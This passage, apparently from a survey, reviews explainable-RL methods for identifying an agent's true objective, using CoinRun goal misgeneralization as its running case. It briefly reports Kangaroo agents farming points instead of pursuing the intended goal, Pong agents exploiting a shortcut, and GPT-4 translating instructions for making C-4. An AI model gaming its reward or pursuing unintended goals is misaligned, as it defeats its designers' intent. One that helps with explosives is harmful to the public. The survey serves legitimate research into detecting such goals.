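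Agents with a separate policy network may have no Q-values to rank states by. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) define critical states using only the policy. A state is critical if the entropy of the action probabilities is below a threshold, meaning that the agent strongly prefers one or a few actions. If Q-values are available, a state is critical when the highest Q-value exceeds the average by more than a threshold. Amir and Amir acknowledged that their own measure can depend on a terrible action that no agent would consider, a weakness that using the average avoids.

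An agent that has learned to act almost deterministically looks decisive in every state, including those where its choice of action matters little. Huang and colleagues therefore trained their agents with soft actor-critic, which rewards them for acting randomly in those states.

One study compared two simulated driving agents with similar crash rates, one averaging a crash every 700 time steps and the other every 640. The second agent had trained for less time and failed in a few simple traffic situations. Sixty people saw both agents in one of three formats, which were ten critical states per agent, random states, or a one-minute video. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in new situations. People who saw critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the second agent (p = 0.001), and the other groups showed no such difference.

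Huang and colleagues don't settle how to judge an agent that performs very well but has the wrong critical states, but they suspect that it will fail somewhere outside its training environment. An agent with an unintended goal could fit this description, since it might treat moments as critical that are irrelevant to the intended task.

Their other experiment suggests that people might miss this sign. The 72 participants saw invented sets of critical states for Pong agents and trusted an agent much less if it took a wrong action in a critical state. But their ratings did not fall significantly when the agent overlooked a critical state or treated a harmless one as critical. In CoinRun there might be nothing odd to notice anyway, because the last jump toward the coin is also the last jump toward the wall.

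### Summaries designed for prediction

Another way to choose clips is to ask what a viewer could work out from them. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, look for the set T of k state–action pairs that maximizes

ρ(π̂(T, M), π*)

Here π* is the agent's policy, M is a model of how the viewer reasons, π̂ is the policy such a viewer would reconstruct from T, and ρ measures how similar the two policies are. Lage and colleagues compared two kinds of viewer. An imitating viewer assumes the agent does the same thing in similar states. A goal-inferring viewer works out which reward would explain the agent's actions and predicts what an agent with that reward would do.

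In simulations, a summary generally worked best for the kind of viewer it was designed for. Imitation predicted the agent's actions more accurately than inferring the reward did in a small Pac-Man game and a simulator of HIV treatment, but less accurately in a grid world. Lage and colleagues then asked 147 people to predict an agent's actions in states outside the summary. People seemed to reason differently in different settings, and matching the summary to their reasoning sometimes helped.

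A viewer who predicts an agent's actions by imitation can be accurate without knowing the agent's goal. Even a viewer who tries to infer the goal can only narrow it down to a set of rewards that would all make the same policy optimal.

*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) uses a language model to find patterns in an agent's behavior and summarize them in prose. In an expert evaluation, the summaries captured the main insights that experts had written down, without significant hallucinations. Users preferred the summaries to clips and identified agents at least as well with them. But the method relies on the language model's general knowledge, which could mislead it if the agent's goal is unusual. For example, a model with general knowledge of platform games might well write that both CoinRun agents head for the coin.

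### Clips in which two agents disagree

Separate summaries of two capable agents can look alike, because both agents recognize the same dangers and deal with them correctly. The algorithm in *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) searches directly for differences between the agents. One agent, the leader, plays the game, and at every step the algorithm checks what the other agent would do. If their choices differ, the other agent takes over for a few steps. The algorithm then restores the game to the point of disagreement, and the leader continues. Afterwards the agents swap roles, because the leader determines which parts of the game they reach.

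Many disagreements are trivial, such as overtaking a car on the left instead of the right. The algorithm therefore ranks them by where they lead:

importance = |V(s_L) − V(s_D)|

The states s_L and s_D are the ones the leader and the other agent, respectively, reach a few steps after they disagree. V is the sum of the two agents' values for a state, with each agent's values rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

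This formula works well when one agent is better than the other, but it can hide a difference in goals. Suppose the coin is halfway along a CoinRun level. The coin-seeker stops at the coin, which it values at 0.9 and the wall-seeker values at 0.2. The wall-seeker runs on to the wall, which it values at 0.9 and the coin-seeker values at 0.2. Both outcomes total 1.1, so the disagreement has an importance of 0. Amitai and Amir describe other ways of ranking disagreements, and one that measured how strongly each agent prefers its own outcome would keep this clip.

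They tested the method on three agents that play Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and a river. The best agent averaged 110,000 points and the others 50,000 and 55,000. Among 74 participants, those who saw disagreements identified the better agent significantly more often than those who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries in all three comparisons. Many in the HIGHLIGHTS group thought the best agent was indecisive, probably because one clip showed it leaping back and forth between logs.

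Their second study comes closer to testing whether people can recognize an objective. They trained three driving agents to avoid collisions and gave each a different additional reward. The first agent was also rewarded for speed and a clear lane ahead, the second for distance from other cars, and the third for speed and staying in the right-hand lane. They showed 45 people pairs of these agents and asked which agent displayed a given trait more strongly. The reward functions determined the correct answers.

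Disagreement clips did significantly better than HIGHLIGHTS in one comparison, mainly because HIGHLIGHTS happened to show the distance-keeping agent only in the right-hand lane. In another comparison, the disagreement clips seemed to mislead people. They showed the clear-lane agent with no cars in its lane, so it drove faster than the other agent and appeared less concerned about keeping its distance. In both cases, viewers mistook a feature of the situation for a preference of the agent.

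### Copying a policy into a readable form

To make a readable copy, researchers can record what an agent does in many states and fit a decision tree to the records. The tree picks an action through a series of tests, such as whether the ball is more than 10 pixels above the paddle. Small errors add up. If a tree matches the agent 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it copies 100 actions in a row is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. One mistake can also take the tree into states that the agent never visited, which the records don't cover.

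VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in 2018, deals with this by collecting examples from the copy's own games:

1. Fit a first tree to states from the original agent's games.
2. Let the tree play, and record the states it reaches.
3. Look up what the original agent would do in each of those states, and add the answers to the training data.
4. Fit a new tree, giving more weight to states where a wrong choice would be costly. For an agent that always takes its best action, the weight is the gap between the best and worst Q-values, as in HIGHLIGHTS.
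5. Repeat, and keep the tree that plays best.

A copy can also be a short program. In 2018, Verma and colleagues defined a small programming language for policies and searched it for the program whose actions came closest to those of a trained network. They tried this on simulated car racing, where a program can combine if-then rules with standard steering and speed controllers.

Agents with memory need a different kind of copy, because their choices depend on more than the current frame. Koul, Greydanus and Fern studied recurrent networks, whose memory is a list of numbers carried from one step to the next. They trained additional networks to compress the memory and the observations into short codes, then recorded which memory code followed which. Merging codes with equivalent effects produced a finite-state machine, a diagram that gives an action for each memory state and uses arrows to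 show how one state leads to another. Three memory states and ten observation codes were enough for one agent that played Pong perfectly. The codes have no names, so a person has to look at the frames that share a code and decide what they have in common.

Researchers usually measure a copy's fidelity as the share of states in which it chooses the same action as the original, or by comparing the scores the two achieve. Both measures depend on the states used for testing. Lage and colleagues, for example, measured accuracy only on states outside the summary, but for the HIV simulator these states came from ordinary episodes under the agent's policy. The test therefore measured whether the reconstruction generalizes to other states that the agent ordinarily visits.

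A high-fidelity copy may also choose its actions for different reasons than the agent does. In ordinary CoinRun levels, a tree that heads for the coin and a tree that heads for the wall could match an agent equally well. Measurement noise or the way the fitting algorithm breaks ties could then determine which tree is selected, so a tree fitted to a coin-seeking agent might test only for the wall. This problem doesn't arise when the tree itself is the agent, because its tests then determine the actions.

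### The shortcut in Pong

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes agents of this kind and reports a flaw in one of the oldest video games. The agents make each decision in three readable stages. The first lists the objects on the screen with properties such as position and color. The second calculates relations between them, such as distance and speed, using a list of functions people chose. The third selects an action from these relations. A small neural network learns this last stage with PPO, and VIPER then turns the network into a decision tree. On nine Atari games, the agents performed about as well as ordinary networks that learn from pixels.

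When Delfosse and colleagues followed a Pong agent's decision through the tree, they found that it depended on the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the opponent's. The agent largely ignored the ball it had to return. They then examined the opponent's movement and found that the game makes its paddle follow the ball with a slight delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 99.6%.

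They confirmed the finding by changing the game. In one version the opponent was invisible but still played, and in another it stopped moving after returning the ball. With the opponent invisible, the scores of both the tree agents and ordinary pixel-based agents fell to the level of random play. Saliency maps of the pixel-based agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked reasonable.

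Removing the opponent from the list of objects solved the problem. Agents trained this way averaged 17.5 points in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for agents that could see the opponent, and they coped when it was invisible.

Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the agents preferred the paddle because the ball flickers on the screen. However, *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) describes the same flaw in a custom version of Pong that gives the agent the ball's position and velocity as numbers, so flicker can't be the whole explanation.

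This is the best evidence that a readable policy can reveal an unsuspected problem in ordinary play. An agent that follows the ball and one that follows the opponent would behave almost identically in normal games, but their trees would contain different questions. The team found the shortcut without first changing the game or looking for that particular one. But the tree could reveal it only because the list of relations included the distance between the paddles. Similarly, a CoinRun tree could mention the end wall only if someone had put walls on the list. The team's own system could not represent the maze in Ms. Pac-Man.

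The tree showed what information the agent used, but that is not quite the same as its objective. Delfosse and colleagues call the flaw goal misalignment, but it is not goal misgeneralization because the agent lost its competence, as in Amidar.

The team's Kangaroo agents did pursue an unintended goal. The player is supposed to climb to a captive baby kangaroo, but the agents stayed on the bottom floor and punched monkeys, which earned more points. Anyone watching an ordinary game could see this, and a strategy summary would probably have shown it too. The fault was in the training reward, and the agents reached the baby once the team added a reward for progress toward it.

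### How the Pong finding held up

Members of the same group later questioned whether avoiding the shortcut requires readable inputs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) trained PPO agents on several versions of the Pong screen, then tested them against the opponent that stops after returning the ball. Scores run from −21 to 21.

| What the agent receives | Ordinary Pong | Opponent stops |
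|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pixels | 21.00 | −4.38 |
| Objects as drawn, background removed | 21.00 | 20.00 |
| White boxes in place of objects | 21.00 | 11.25 |
| Boxes colored by type of object | 21.00 | 8.25 |
| A separate layer for each type of object | 21.00 | 12.44 |
| A list of object positions and properties | 21.00 | −21.00 |

The most readable input, the list, produced the agents that depended most heavily on the opponent. Keeping the input as an image but removing the background nearly eliminated this dependence. Blüml and colleagues think this is because convolutional networks favor things that are close together, and the ball touches the agent's paddle. The masks did not help consistently in other games when the researchers changed the rules.

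The results also show limits to what we can learn about an ordinary agent from a readable one. The pixel-based agents lost badly but still won some points, so they probably relied on the opponent less completely than the agents with the list did.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai et al., 2025) extended the tests to other games with HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations on 33 Atari games. Most of the variations make a game easier or leave its difficulty about the same. In Freeway, for example, where a chicken has to cross a road, one variation stops all the cars.

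More than 120 people learned one game each and then played a variation of it. On average they improved in 13 of the 15 games tested. The pixel-based agents usually got much worse, and even the most robust of them lost more than half its performance in 10 games. The decision-tree agents lost less than 30% in nine games but still did badly after most changes to the rules.

Blüml and colleagues now argue that changing the environment is the only way to show explicitly that a black-box agent relies on a shortcut. The Pong case partly supports this, since the team needed the altered games to show that pixel-based agents had the same flaw. But the team knew which alteration to try because they had read the tree.

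### States that nobody visited

Strategy summaries and fitted copies both start from a sample of states, so neither will show a difference between two agents that appears only outside that sample. HIGHLIGHTS could still choose different clips for the two agents if their Q-values differed, but both sets would show the same kind of play. Searching a larger collection of recordings doesn't help if none of them contains the relevant situation. ASQ-IT, a tool that Rachum and colleagues discuss, lets users describe the start and end of a scene and finds matching clips, but it can only search games the agent has already played.

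Disagreement summaries can get round this if the leader reaches a state where the agents would choose different actions. For CoinRun, researchers could compare an ordinary agent with one trained with the coin in varied positions, running both in many randomly generated levels. If a few of those levels had the coin in an unusual place, the summary could show one agent running past it, provided that the ranking did not discard the clip. The researchers would not need to know beforehand that the coin's position mattered, but the level generator would have to vary it, and they would need a second agent without the first one's unintended goal.

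A collection of game variations like HackAtari provides new situations without a second agent. A drop in score shows that the agent depended on something the variation changed, but it doesn't identify the agent's goal. An agent that pursues an unintended goal will keep its score in every variation where that goal still coincides with the intended one.

Rachum and colleagues propose a more targeted approach in BXRL (behavior-explainable reinforcement learning). They argue that explaining a single action is often too narrow and explaining a whole policy too broad. Their example is a music service that plays the same song in response to 10% of requests. The song may be a reasonable choice each time, and the rest of the policy may be fine, so the repetition needs explaining. They define a behavior as any function m that assigns a number to a policy, where a higher number means the policy shows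 the behavior more strongly.

For CoinRun, a suitable measure would be

m(π) = E_{o∼D}[π(right | o)]

This is the average probability of moving right over a set D of frames in which the coin lies to the left. A coin-seeker should score close to 0 and a wall-seeker close to 1. Researchers can construct the frames themselves, so D can include situations that neither agent has met. But Rachum and colleagues warn that a policy may act arbitrarily on observations it never encounters, so a strange result on an artificial frame might reveal nothing about what the agent would do in a real game.

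They have not yet built a method that explains such a number, but they suggest adapting existing techniques, including one that traces an action back to the training experiences that made it more likely. Applied to this measure, that technique might show which levels the agent learned to keep moving right from. The measure would still need a second set of frames, with the agent already beyond the wall, to distinguish an agent that seeks the wall from one that always moves right.

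## Explanations by expected outcome and intention

Clips and readable copies describe what an agent does, but people explaining someone's action more often give its purpose. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) cites an estimate that about 70% of everyday explanations of actions refer to intentions, and it introduces a method that describes what an agent expects to happen as a result of its action. This method and its successors come closest to stating what an agent is trying to do. Their main weakness is that an agent also expects many things it is not trying to bring about.

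### Belief maps

A Q-value gives the total reward an agent expects but not the events that make up the total. Yau and colleagues preserve those events in a belief map, which the agent learns alongside its Q-values. For each state s and action a, the map H(s, a) has one cell for every state–action pair in the game. The number in a cell is how often the agent expects to pass through that pair, with later visits discounted. Whenever Q-learning adjusts a Q-value, the software adjusts the corresponding map:

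H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [1_{s,a} + γ H(s′, a*) − H(s, a)]

Here α is the size of the learning step, s′ is the state the agent reached, and a* is the action with the highest Q-value there. 1_{s,a} is a map with 1 in the cell for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. Each update therefore moves the map toward the current visit plus the discounted visits expected from the next state.

In the four-square corridor, with a coin worth 10 on D and γ = 0.9, an agent on square B ends up with these maps:

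| Cell | Reward | Map for "right" | Map for "left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| On A, step right | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| On B, step left | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| On B, step right | 0 | 1 | 0.81 |
| On C, step right | 10 | 0.9 | 0.729 |

Multiplying each cell by its reward and adding up the results gives 9 for "right" and 7.29 for "left", which are the Q-values. Yau and colleagues call a map consistent if this works for every state and action:

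Σ_{x,u} H(s, a)[x, u] · R(x, u) = Q(s, a)

The sum runs over all states x and actions u. Yau and colleagues prove that the map stays consistent throughout training if it and the Q-values both start at zero, which makes the two sides equal at the beginning. Each update moves both sides by the same fraction α toward a target, and multiplying the map's target by the rewards gives r + γQ(s′, a*), the Q-learning target. The proof does not cover deep Q-learning, because neural networks start from random numbers. There, Yau and colleagues rely on experiments in which the maps looked sensible.

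They used blackjack to compare a well-trained agent with a poor one that had learned from a small, fixed set of recorded experience. In their example, the player's cards add up to 7, the dealer shows 5, and the agent takes another card. The poor agent's map gives more weight to going bust, which explains why this agent stops drawing too early. No single card can take a hand of 7 over 21, so the map must also reflect later draws.

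The belief map explains the poor agent's caution because it shows the odds that the agent's limited training led it to expect. Simulating games from the same hand would not have explained it, because the simulation shows how often the agent goes bust if it plays on given the true odds of the cards.

Yau and colleagues also compared maps for different actions. In a game where a taxi fetches a passenger and drives to a destination, the maps for the best and second-best actions sometimes showed two equally good routes. In another state, the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck where it was.

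Belief maps suit small games such as the taxi game, which has 500 states, but an Atari game has far too many possible screens to give each one a cell. Yau and colleagues suggest predicting concepts that people recognize, which somebody would have to choose. The explanation of a chess move might then be that it will lead to a pinned knight.

A belief map would fail the two-agent test. In ordinary CoinRun levels, the coin-seeker and the wall-seeker both expect to reach the end of the level, where the coin and the wall are together. Multiplying the map by the rewards doesn't help, because the rewards are the designers', so the calculation would attribute all the value to the coin for either agent.

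### What a Q-value leaves open

Yau and colleagues argue that nobody can reconstruct such explanations from a trained agent's Q-values. Their proof uses a game with two moves and no discounting. The first move, up or down, earns nothing. The second earns 2 points if it repeats the first and 1 if it doesn't. An agent that plays well therefore values the starting position at 2, whether it expects to go up twice or down twice. Since the value is the same for both paths, nobody can tell from it which one the agent expects to take. They conclude that no post-hoc method can produce such explanations, so the agent has to collect the information during training.

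The proof does not support a conclusion that broad. A single value does not determine the path, but a trained agent has a value for every action in every state. Once the agent in the example has gone up, its Q-values are 2 for "up" and 1 for "down", so it will go up again. Only the first move is undetermined, because the agent values both options equally. If it breaks ties at random, the correct prediction is that it will take each path half the time. Anyone who has the full policy, including the rule for ties, and can simulate the environment can work out what the agent will do.

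If an agent learned the wrong expectations, simulation cannot recover them. Suppose a win at blackjack is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A Q-value of −0.2 could mean that the agent expects to win 40% of the time and lose 60%, or to draw 80% of the time and lose 20%. Simulated games give the true frequencies, which may match neither expectation. An observer who knows the rules can work backward from a full table of Q-values to a reward, but not to the hands that the agent saw in training. The agent's expectations can be recovered only if an engineer kept those hands and repeats the training with a belief map.

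This matters most for debugging a badly trained agent. If an agent has learned its environment well, the future it expects should largely match a simulated one, which is easier to obtain.

### Forecasts for each time step

A belief map adds up all future visits to a state without showing when they will happen. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) introduces temporal reward decomposition, which splits the Q-value by time step. The method predicts the reward at each of the next N steps and the total reward after that. These N + 1 numbers add up to the ordinary Q-value.

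In their example, a drone can fly up to a treasure worth 4 points or down along a row of four coins worth 1 point each. With γ = 0.95, the predictions are:

- up: 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26, a total of 3.26
- down: 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, a total of 3.52

The two Q-values are close, but the predictions show that one route gives rewards steadily and the other gives a single reward at the end. The undiscounted rewards are equal, so the drone goes down only because it gets some of the points sooner. Nobody could tell this from the totals, since many different reward sequences add up to 3.52.

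The method requires a network with more outputs and a different training target. The first output learns from the reward the agent has just received. Each later output learns from the next state's prediction for one step earlier, because a reward five steps away now will be four steps away after the next move. Towers and colleagues found that training the outputs only on their total did not produce the right sequence.

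The researchers used trained Deep Q-Networks for three Atari games to teach new networks, first from recorded play and then in the game itself, so they did not have to train agents from scratch. In one run, the new networks outscored the originals in all three games: 399 to 386.9 in Breakout, 1,444 to 1,324 in Space Invaders and 2,756 to 2,433 in Ms. Pac-Man. However, the explanations describe the new networks, which may not expect the same outcomes as the originals.

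In Space Invaders, a retrained agent expected a reward every eight or nine steps, which is about how often it can shoot an alien. In the submarine game Seaquest, the predicted rewards for firing and for waiting differed by two brief spikes and then converged, because waiting would only delay the reward a little. Towers and colleagues also made separate saliency maps for near and distant rewards. In Breakout, the ball mattered most for the next step's reward, and the bricks mattered more for the reward 40 steps ahead.

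Such forecasts show when an agent will receive rewards but not what it will do to earn them. Towers, Du and colleagues found in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) that people who saw summaries of these forecasts identified an agent's goal correctly only 34.9% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. For the two CoinRun agents, the forecast would show a single reward at the end of the level.

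*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* also forecasts events, such as picking up a passenger, and gives the probability of each event at each future step. It works on a finished policy and does not need the agent's Q-values. It learns the expected number of events within one step, then two steps, and so on, building each estimate on the one before. Subtracting consecutive totals gives the probability for a particular step. The method requires querying the policy for its actions, and it requires data from the environment that includes every action often enough. This data can come from another agent's play, so the forecasts also cover actions that the policy would not choose.

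The method explains future outcomes post hoc, which Yau and colleagues had ruled out. This is possible because the software learns from new data about the environment as well as from the finished agent. Its forecasts describe what the policy will lead to, so they would not reveal the poor blackjack player's mistaken estimates of the odds.

The researchers tested it on a taxi that uses a unit of fuel for every attempted move and gets stuck in traffic 10% of the time. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi was likely to pick up its passenger at step 4 or 5 and finish at step 9 or 10. With 9 units, it was likely to refuel first and not pick up the passenger until about step 18. Comparing the forecasts reveals a threshold in the policy that would be hard to find by watching a few trips.

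Average errors were very small, but some forecasts were much less accurate. For actions that the policy chose, the largest error in a predicted probability was typically between 0.12 and 0.28, depending on the event. For rejected actions, it was as high as 0.78 for one type of event. Comparisons with what would have happened otherwise are therefore less dependable than forecasts of what the policy will do.

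In another state, the taxi drove straight toward its passenger although it had about a 50% chance of running out of fuel at step 6. The training reward penalized running out heavily, by 100 points. An accurate forecast of the taxi's future prominently includes this outcome, but the event probabilities don't show that it is unwanted.

### Intentions from an analyst's list

Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, attribute intentions to agents whose inner workings and rewards are unknown. They tested the method on Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and deliver onion soup together. An analyst proceeds as follows:

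1. Record the agent's play and describe each state in a few readable terms, such as "holding soup" or "pot is empty".
2. Build a graph with a node for each description. The links give the probability that the agent takes a certain action and arrives at a certain next node.
3. List possible desires. Each consists of a set of states and an action that would fulfill the desire there, such as using the serving counter while holding soup.
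4. For every node, calculate the probability that the agent will eventually fulfill each desire. This number is the intention.
5. Attribute the intention to the agent wherever the number reaches a chosen threshold, such as 0.5.

If a cook holding soup has an 80% chance of reaching the counter and a 90% chance of serving the soup once there, its intention to serve is at least 0.72. With a threshold of 0.5, the software would answer "What do you intend to do?" with "serve soup". To explain an action, the software looks for a desire that the action makes more likely to be fulfilled.

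Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use two measures of success. Interpretability is the share of time in which the software attributes at least one intention to the agent, and reliability is the probability that the agent fulfills an attributed intention. The best result was for an agent in a kitchen divided by a counter. The software attributed an intention to it 77% of the time, and the agent fulfilled attributed intentions with a probability of 91%. In a cramped kitchen, the software attributed an intention to agents that specialized in delivering soup only about 15% of the time.

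The reliability figure is less impressive than it sounds. It is the average intention over states where the intention has already passed the threshold, so with a threshold of 0.5 it can't fall below 50%. The method also attributed intentions to an agent that chose its actions at random and so had none. That agent scored high on reliability because, in a few states, random moves were likely to fulfill one of the desires eventually. Such states made up less than 0.1% of its time in the cramped kitchen, so the agent could still be identified by its low interpretability score.

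Gaps in the attributed intentions can be informative. In one game, an agent had no attributable intention from about step 200 to step 280. The researchers examined those states and found that both pots were full and the agent's partner was not passing it a plate. Later the agent got stuck while holding soup, apparently distracted by an onion on the counter. The researchers used the graph to decide which states to examine, but worked out the cause themselves.

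Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, applied the method to 830 short recordings of a car in city traffic. The desires they listed included safe ones, such as keeping in lane, and unsafe ones, such as ignoring a stop sign. They could attribute some intention to the car 75.7% of the time, and those intentions had a 92.0% probability of being fulfilled.

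One of the unsafe desires was to ignore pedestrians, which the car fulfilled by doing anything other than braking at medium or high speed while a pedestrian was on the roadway in front of it. The software rarely attributed this intention, but when it did, the probability of fulfillment was 85.5%. A car that passes someone standing safely in another lane would meet this definition. Montese and colleagues acknowledge that their categories miss such distinctions, yet they describe these as cases in which the vehicle intentionally ignores people, although the recordings show only that it did not brake.

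A missing desire can also cause errors. In one recording, the car braked when another vehicle cut in, but the list of desires did not include avoiding a collision. The software instead explained the braking as furthering a lane change to the left, because braking had a 20% chance of raising that intention by 0.008. Montese and colleagues recognized that the real reason was probably missing and proposed adding desires such as avoiding obstacles.

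In CoinRun, an analyst could list "take the coin" and "reach the wall" as possible intentions. In ordinary levels, the two agents would almost certainly do both, so the software would attribute both intentions to each agent.

### Expected outcomes and wanted outcomes

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that separates the reasons for an action from its other effects. An agent intends to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action at least as good for the agent as the one it chose.

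In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose Bob values the payment at 10, the trouble and risk of starting a fire at −2, and the loss of Alice's car at 0.

| What is guaranteed without a fire | Value of starting the fire | Value of not starting it | Did Bob intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 0 | |
| The insurance payment | 8 | 10 | Yes |
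| The destruction of Alice's car | 8 | 0 | No |

A forecast of Bob's future would give the payment and the wrecked car equally high probabilities. But only the payment is a reason for the fire, because Bob would not burn the garage if he were going to get the money anyway.

An agent can also intend an unlikely outcome. Ward and colleagues imagine a robot surgeon whose patient will certainly die without an operation and will probably die with one. The robot operates to save the patient, even though death is the expected outcome. An analyst using a policy graph with a threshold of 0.5 would not attribute to the robot an intention to save the patient. If the analyst had listed the patient's death as a possible desire, they would attribute an intention to bring about that death instead.

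The definition covers means as well as ends. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, to operate the machine and to prevent anyone from switching it off first, because it would skip any of these steps if its result were already guaranteed. Identifying an intended outcome therefore does not establish that it is the agent's final goal.

An agent may act for several reasons, none of which is enough by itself. For example, Alice gives to charity to help people, impress her friends and reduce her taxes, but she would keep the money if giving brought only one of these benefits. Ward and colleagues therefore look for a set of outcomes that, if guaranteed together, would make the alternative action just as good. They require that no smaller set would do, which excludes side effects, such as the charity's newsletter, that could otherwise be added without changing the result. A similar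 condition restricts the guarantee to the circumstances in which it is needed, so that a lucky result does not count as intended if it would have happened whatever the agent did.

In symbols, the agent follows policy π and could have followed π̂. It intends the outcomes Y if Y is a smallest set for which

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U, with Y fixed as π would have made it]

U is the agent's utility, and the agent's own understanding of cause and effect determines both expectations. The test requires knowing U, but someone who knew U would have little need for the test, so Ward and colleagues also give a version based on behavior, in which an experimenter fixes the outcome in the environment and sees whether the agent changes its policy. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the agent acts optimally after every possible change to the environment and keeps its old policy only when that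 policy is strictly better than the alternative.

### Applying the counterfactual test

Ward and colleagues apply the behavioral version to the CoinRun agents. The agent trained on ordinary levels kept running to the end of the level even when the coin was directly in front of it, so it did not intend to get the coin. The agent trained with the coin in varied places no longer headed for the end in that situation, so it did intend to get the coin.

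By the same reasoning, the first agent did not intend to reach the wall either, since it continued through the wall when it could. An agent that intended only to reach the wall would have had no reason to continue.

To use the test on another agent, an experimenter would have to:

1. Name an outcome that the agent might be pursuing.
2. Work out what else in the environment depends on that outcome, using a causal model that the agent shares.
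3. Guarantee the outcome in a way the agent can detect, while leaving everything else that matters to the agent unchanged.
4. Check whether the agent changes its policy.
5. Repeat the test with combinations of outcomes, in case the agent has several reasons.

The first step requires a list of candidate outcomes, as a policy graph does, but the test can reject an outcome that the agent reliably brings about as a side effect. The last step soon becomes impractical as the list grows, since ten candidates have 1,023 possible combinations. Ward and colleagues did not check combinations for CoinRun, so their result shows only that the coin by itself was not a sufficient reason for the first agent's policy.

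Guaranteeing an outcome is also difficult. A coin in front of the agent is easy to get, but the agent still has to take it. A stricter experiment would give the agent the coin at the start and let the level continue. However, CoinRun levels normally end when the agent takes the coin, so the agent would be in a situation it had never met in training, and its behavior there might not reflect its goal.

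Ward and colleagues encountered a related problem with GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. Some of their tests gave sensible results. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. This change suggests that its first answer was intended to get the user medical attention. In another test, the researchers told it to get a user to say "banana". It stopped trying once the user had said the word, but kept trying if the user said "apple".

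They then asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, because it changed its behavior once that outcome was guaranteed. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Alternatively, the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the added sentence did more than guarantee the outcome.

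This test can also give a false result when the agent is incompetent. When researchers filled in a line for the Amidar agent, its play collapsed. Under this test, the change would count as evidence that the agent had intended to fill in that line, although it had only failed to cope with an unfamiliar board. Ward and colleagues' proof excludes such agents by assuming optimal behavior after every change, so an experimenter would have to check separately that the agent still plays competently once the outcome is fixed.

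## Why behavior alone does not settle the objective

Testing for intention in this way requires an experimenter who can manipulate the environment. Many researchers have instead used inverse reinforcement learning to try to infer the reward that would explain an agent's ordinary behavior. This method needs a model of how the agent turns rewards into actions. The simplest model is that the agent always takes the best action.

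Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. This set always includes useless rewards. In a task that never ends, a constant reward makes every policy optimal. A reward of 0 everywhere does the same in tasks that do end, so it fits an agent that collects coins and an agent that runs in circles equally well. Another useless reward gives 1 point for whatever the agent does in each state and 0 for any other action, which fits the behavior perfectly but only restates it.

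Ng and Russell dealt with this by choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives most clearly. Researchers still need such rules. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) discourages rewards that make unobserved actions look optimal, then picks the reward that most favors the observed agents over a policy known to be much worse. These rules select one convenient reward from the set, but the behavior does not show that the agent is pursuing it.

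### Two rewards with the same best policy

Constant rewards are easy to recognize and discard. Plausible rewards that imply different goals but lead to the same policy are a bigger problem, and potential-based shaping can produce an unlimited number of them. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied which changes to a reward leave the best policy unchanged. Designers need to know this when they add shaping rewards like those in Lunar Lander.

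The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is 0 for states where the game ends. The reward for a step from s to s′ then becomes

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the corridor has only three squares, A, B and C, with the coin on C. Entering C earns 10 points and ends the game, and γ is 0.9. The designer gives B a potential of 10 and the other squares a potential of 0. Stepping right from A now earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and stepping onto the coin earns 10 + 0 − 10 = 0.

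| Step | Coin reward | Shaped reward | Q-value, coin reward | Q-value, shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, left | 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| A, right | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| B, left | 0 | −10 | 8.1 | −1.9 |
| B, right | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The shaped reward gives nothing for the coin. Anyone reading it would think the agent's goal was to reach the middle square and avoid going back. Yet "right" is the best action on both squares under either reward, and by the same margins, 0.9 on A and 1.9 on B. So the two rewards would produce the same behavior even in an agent that sometimes makes mistakes, as long as the size of the margin determines how often it makes them.

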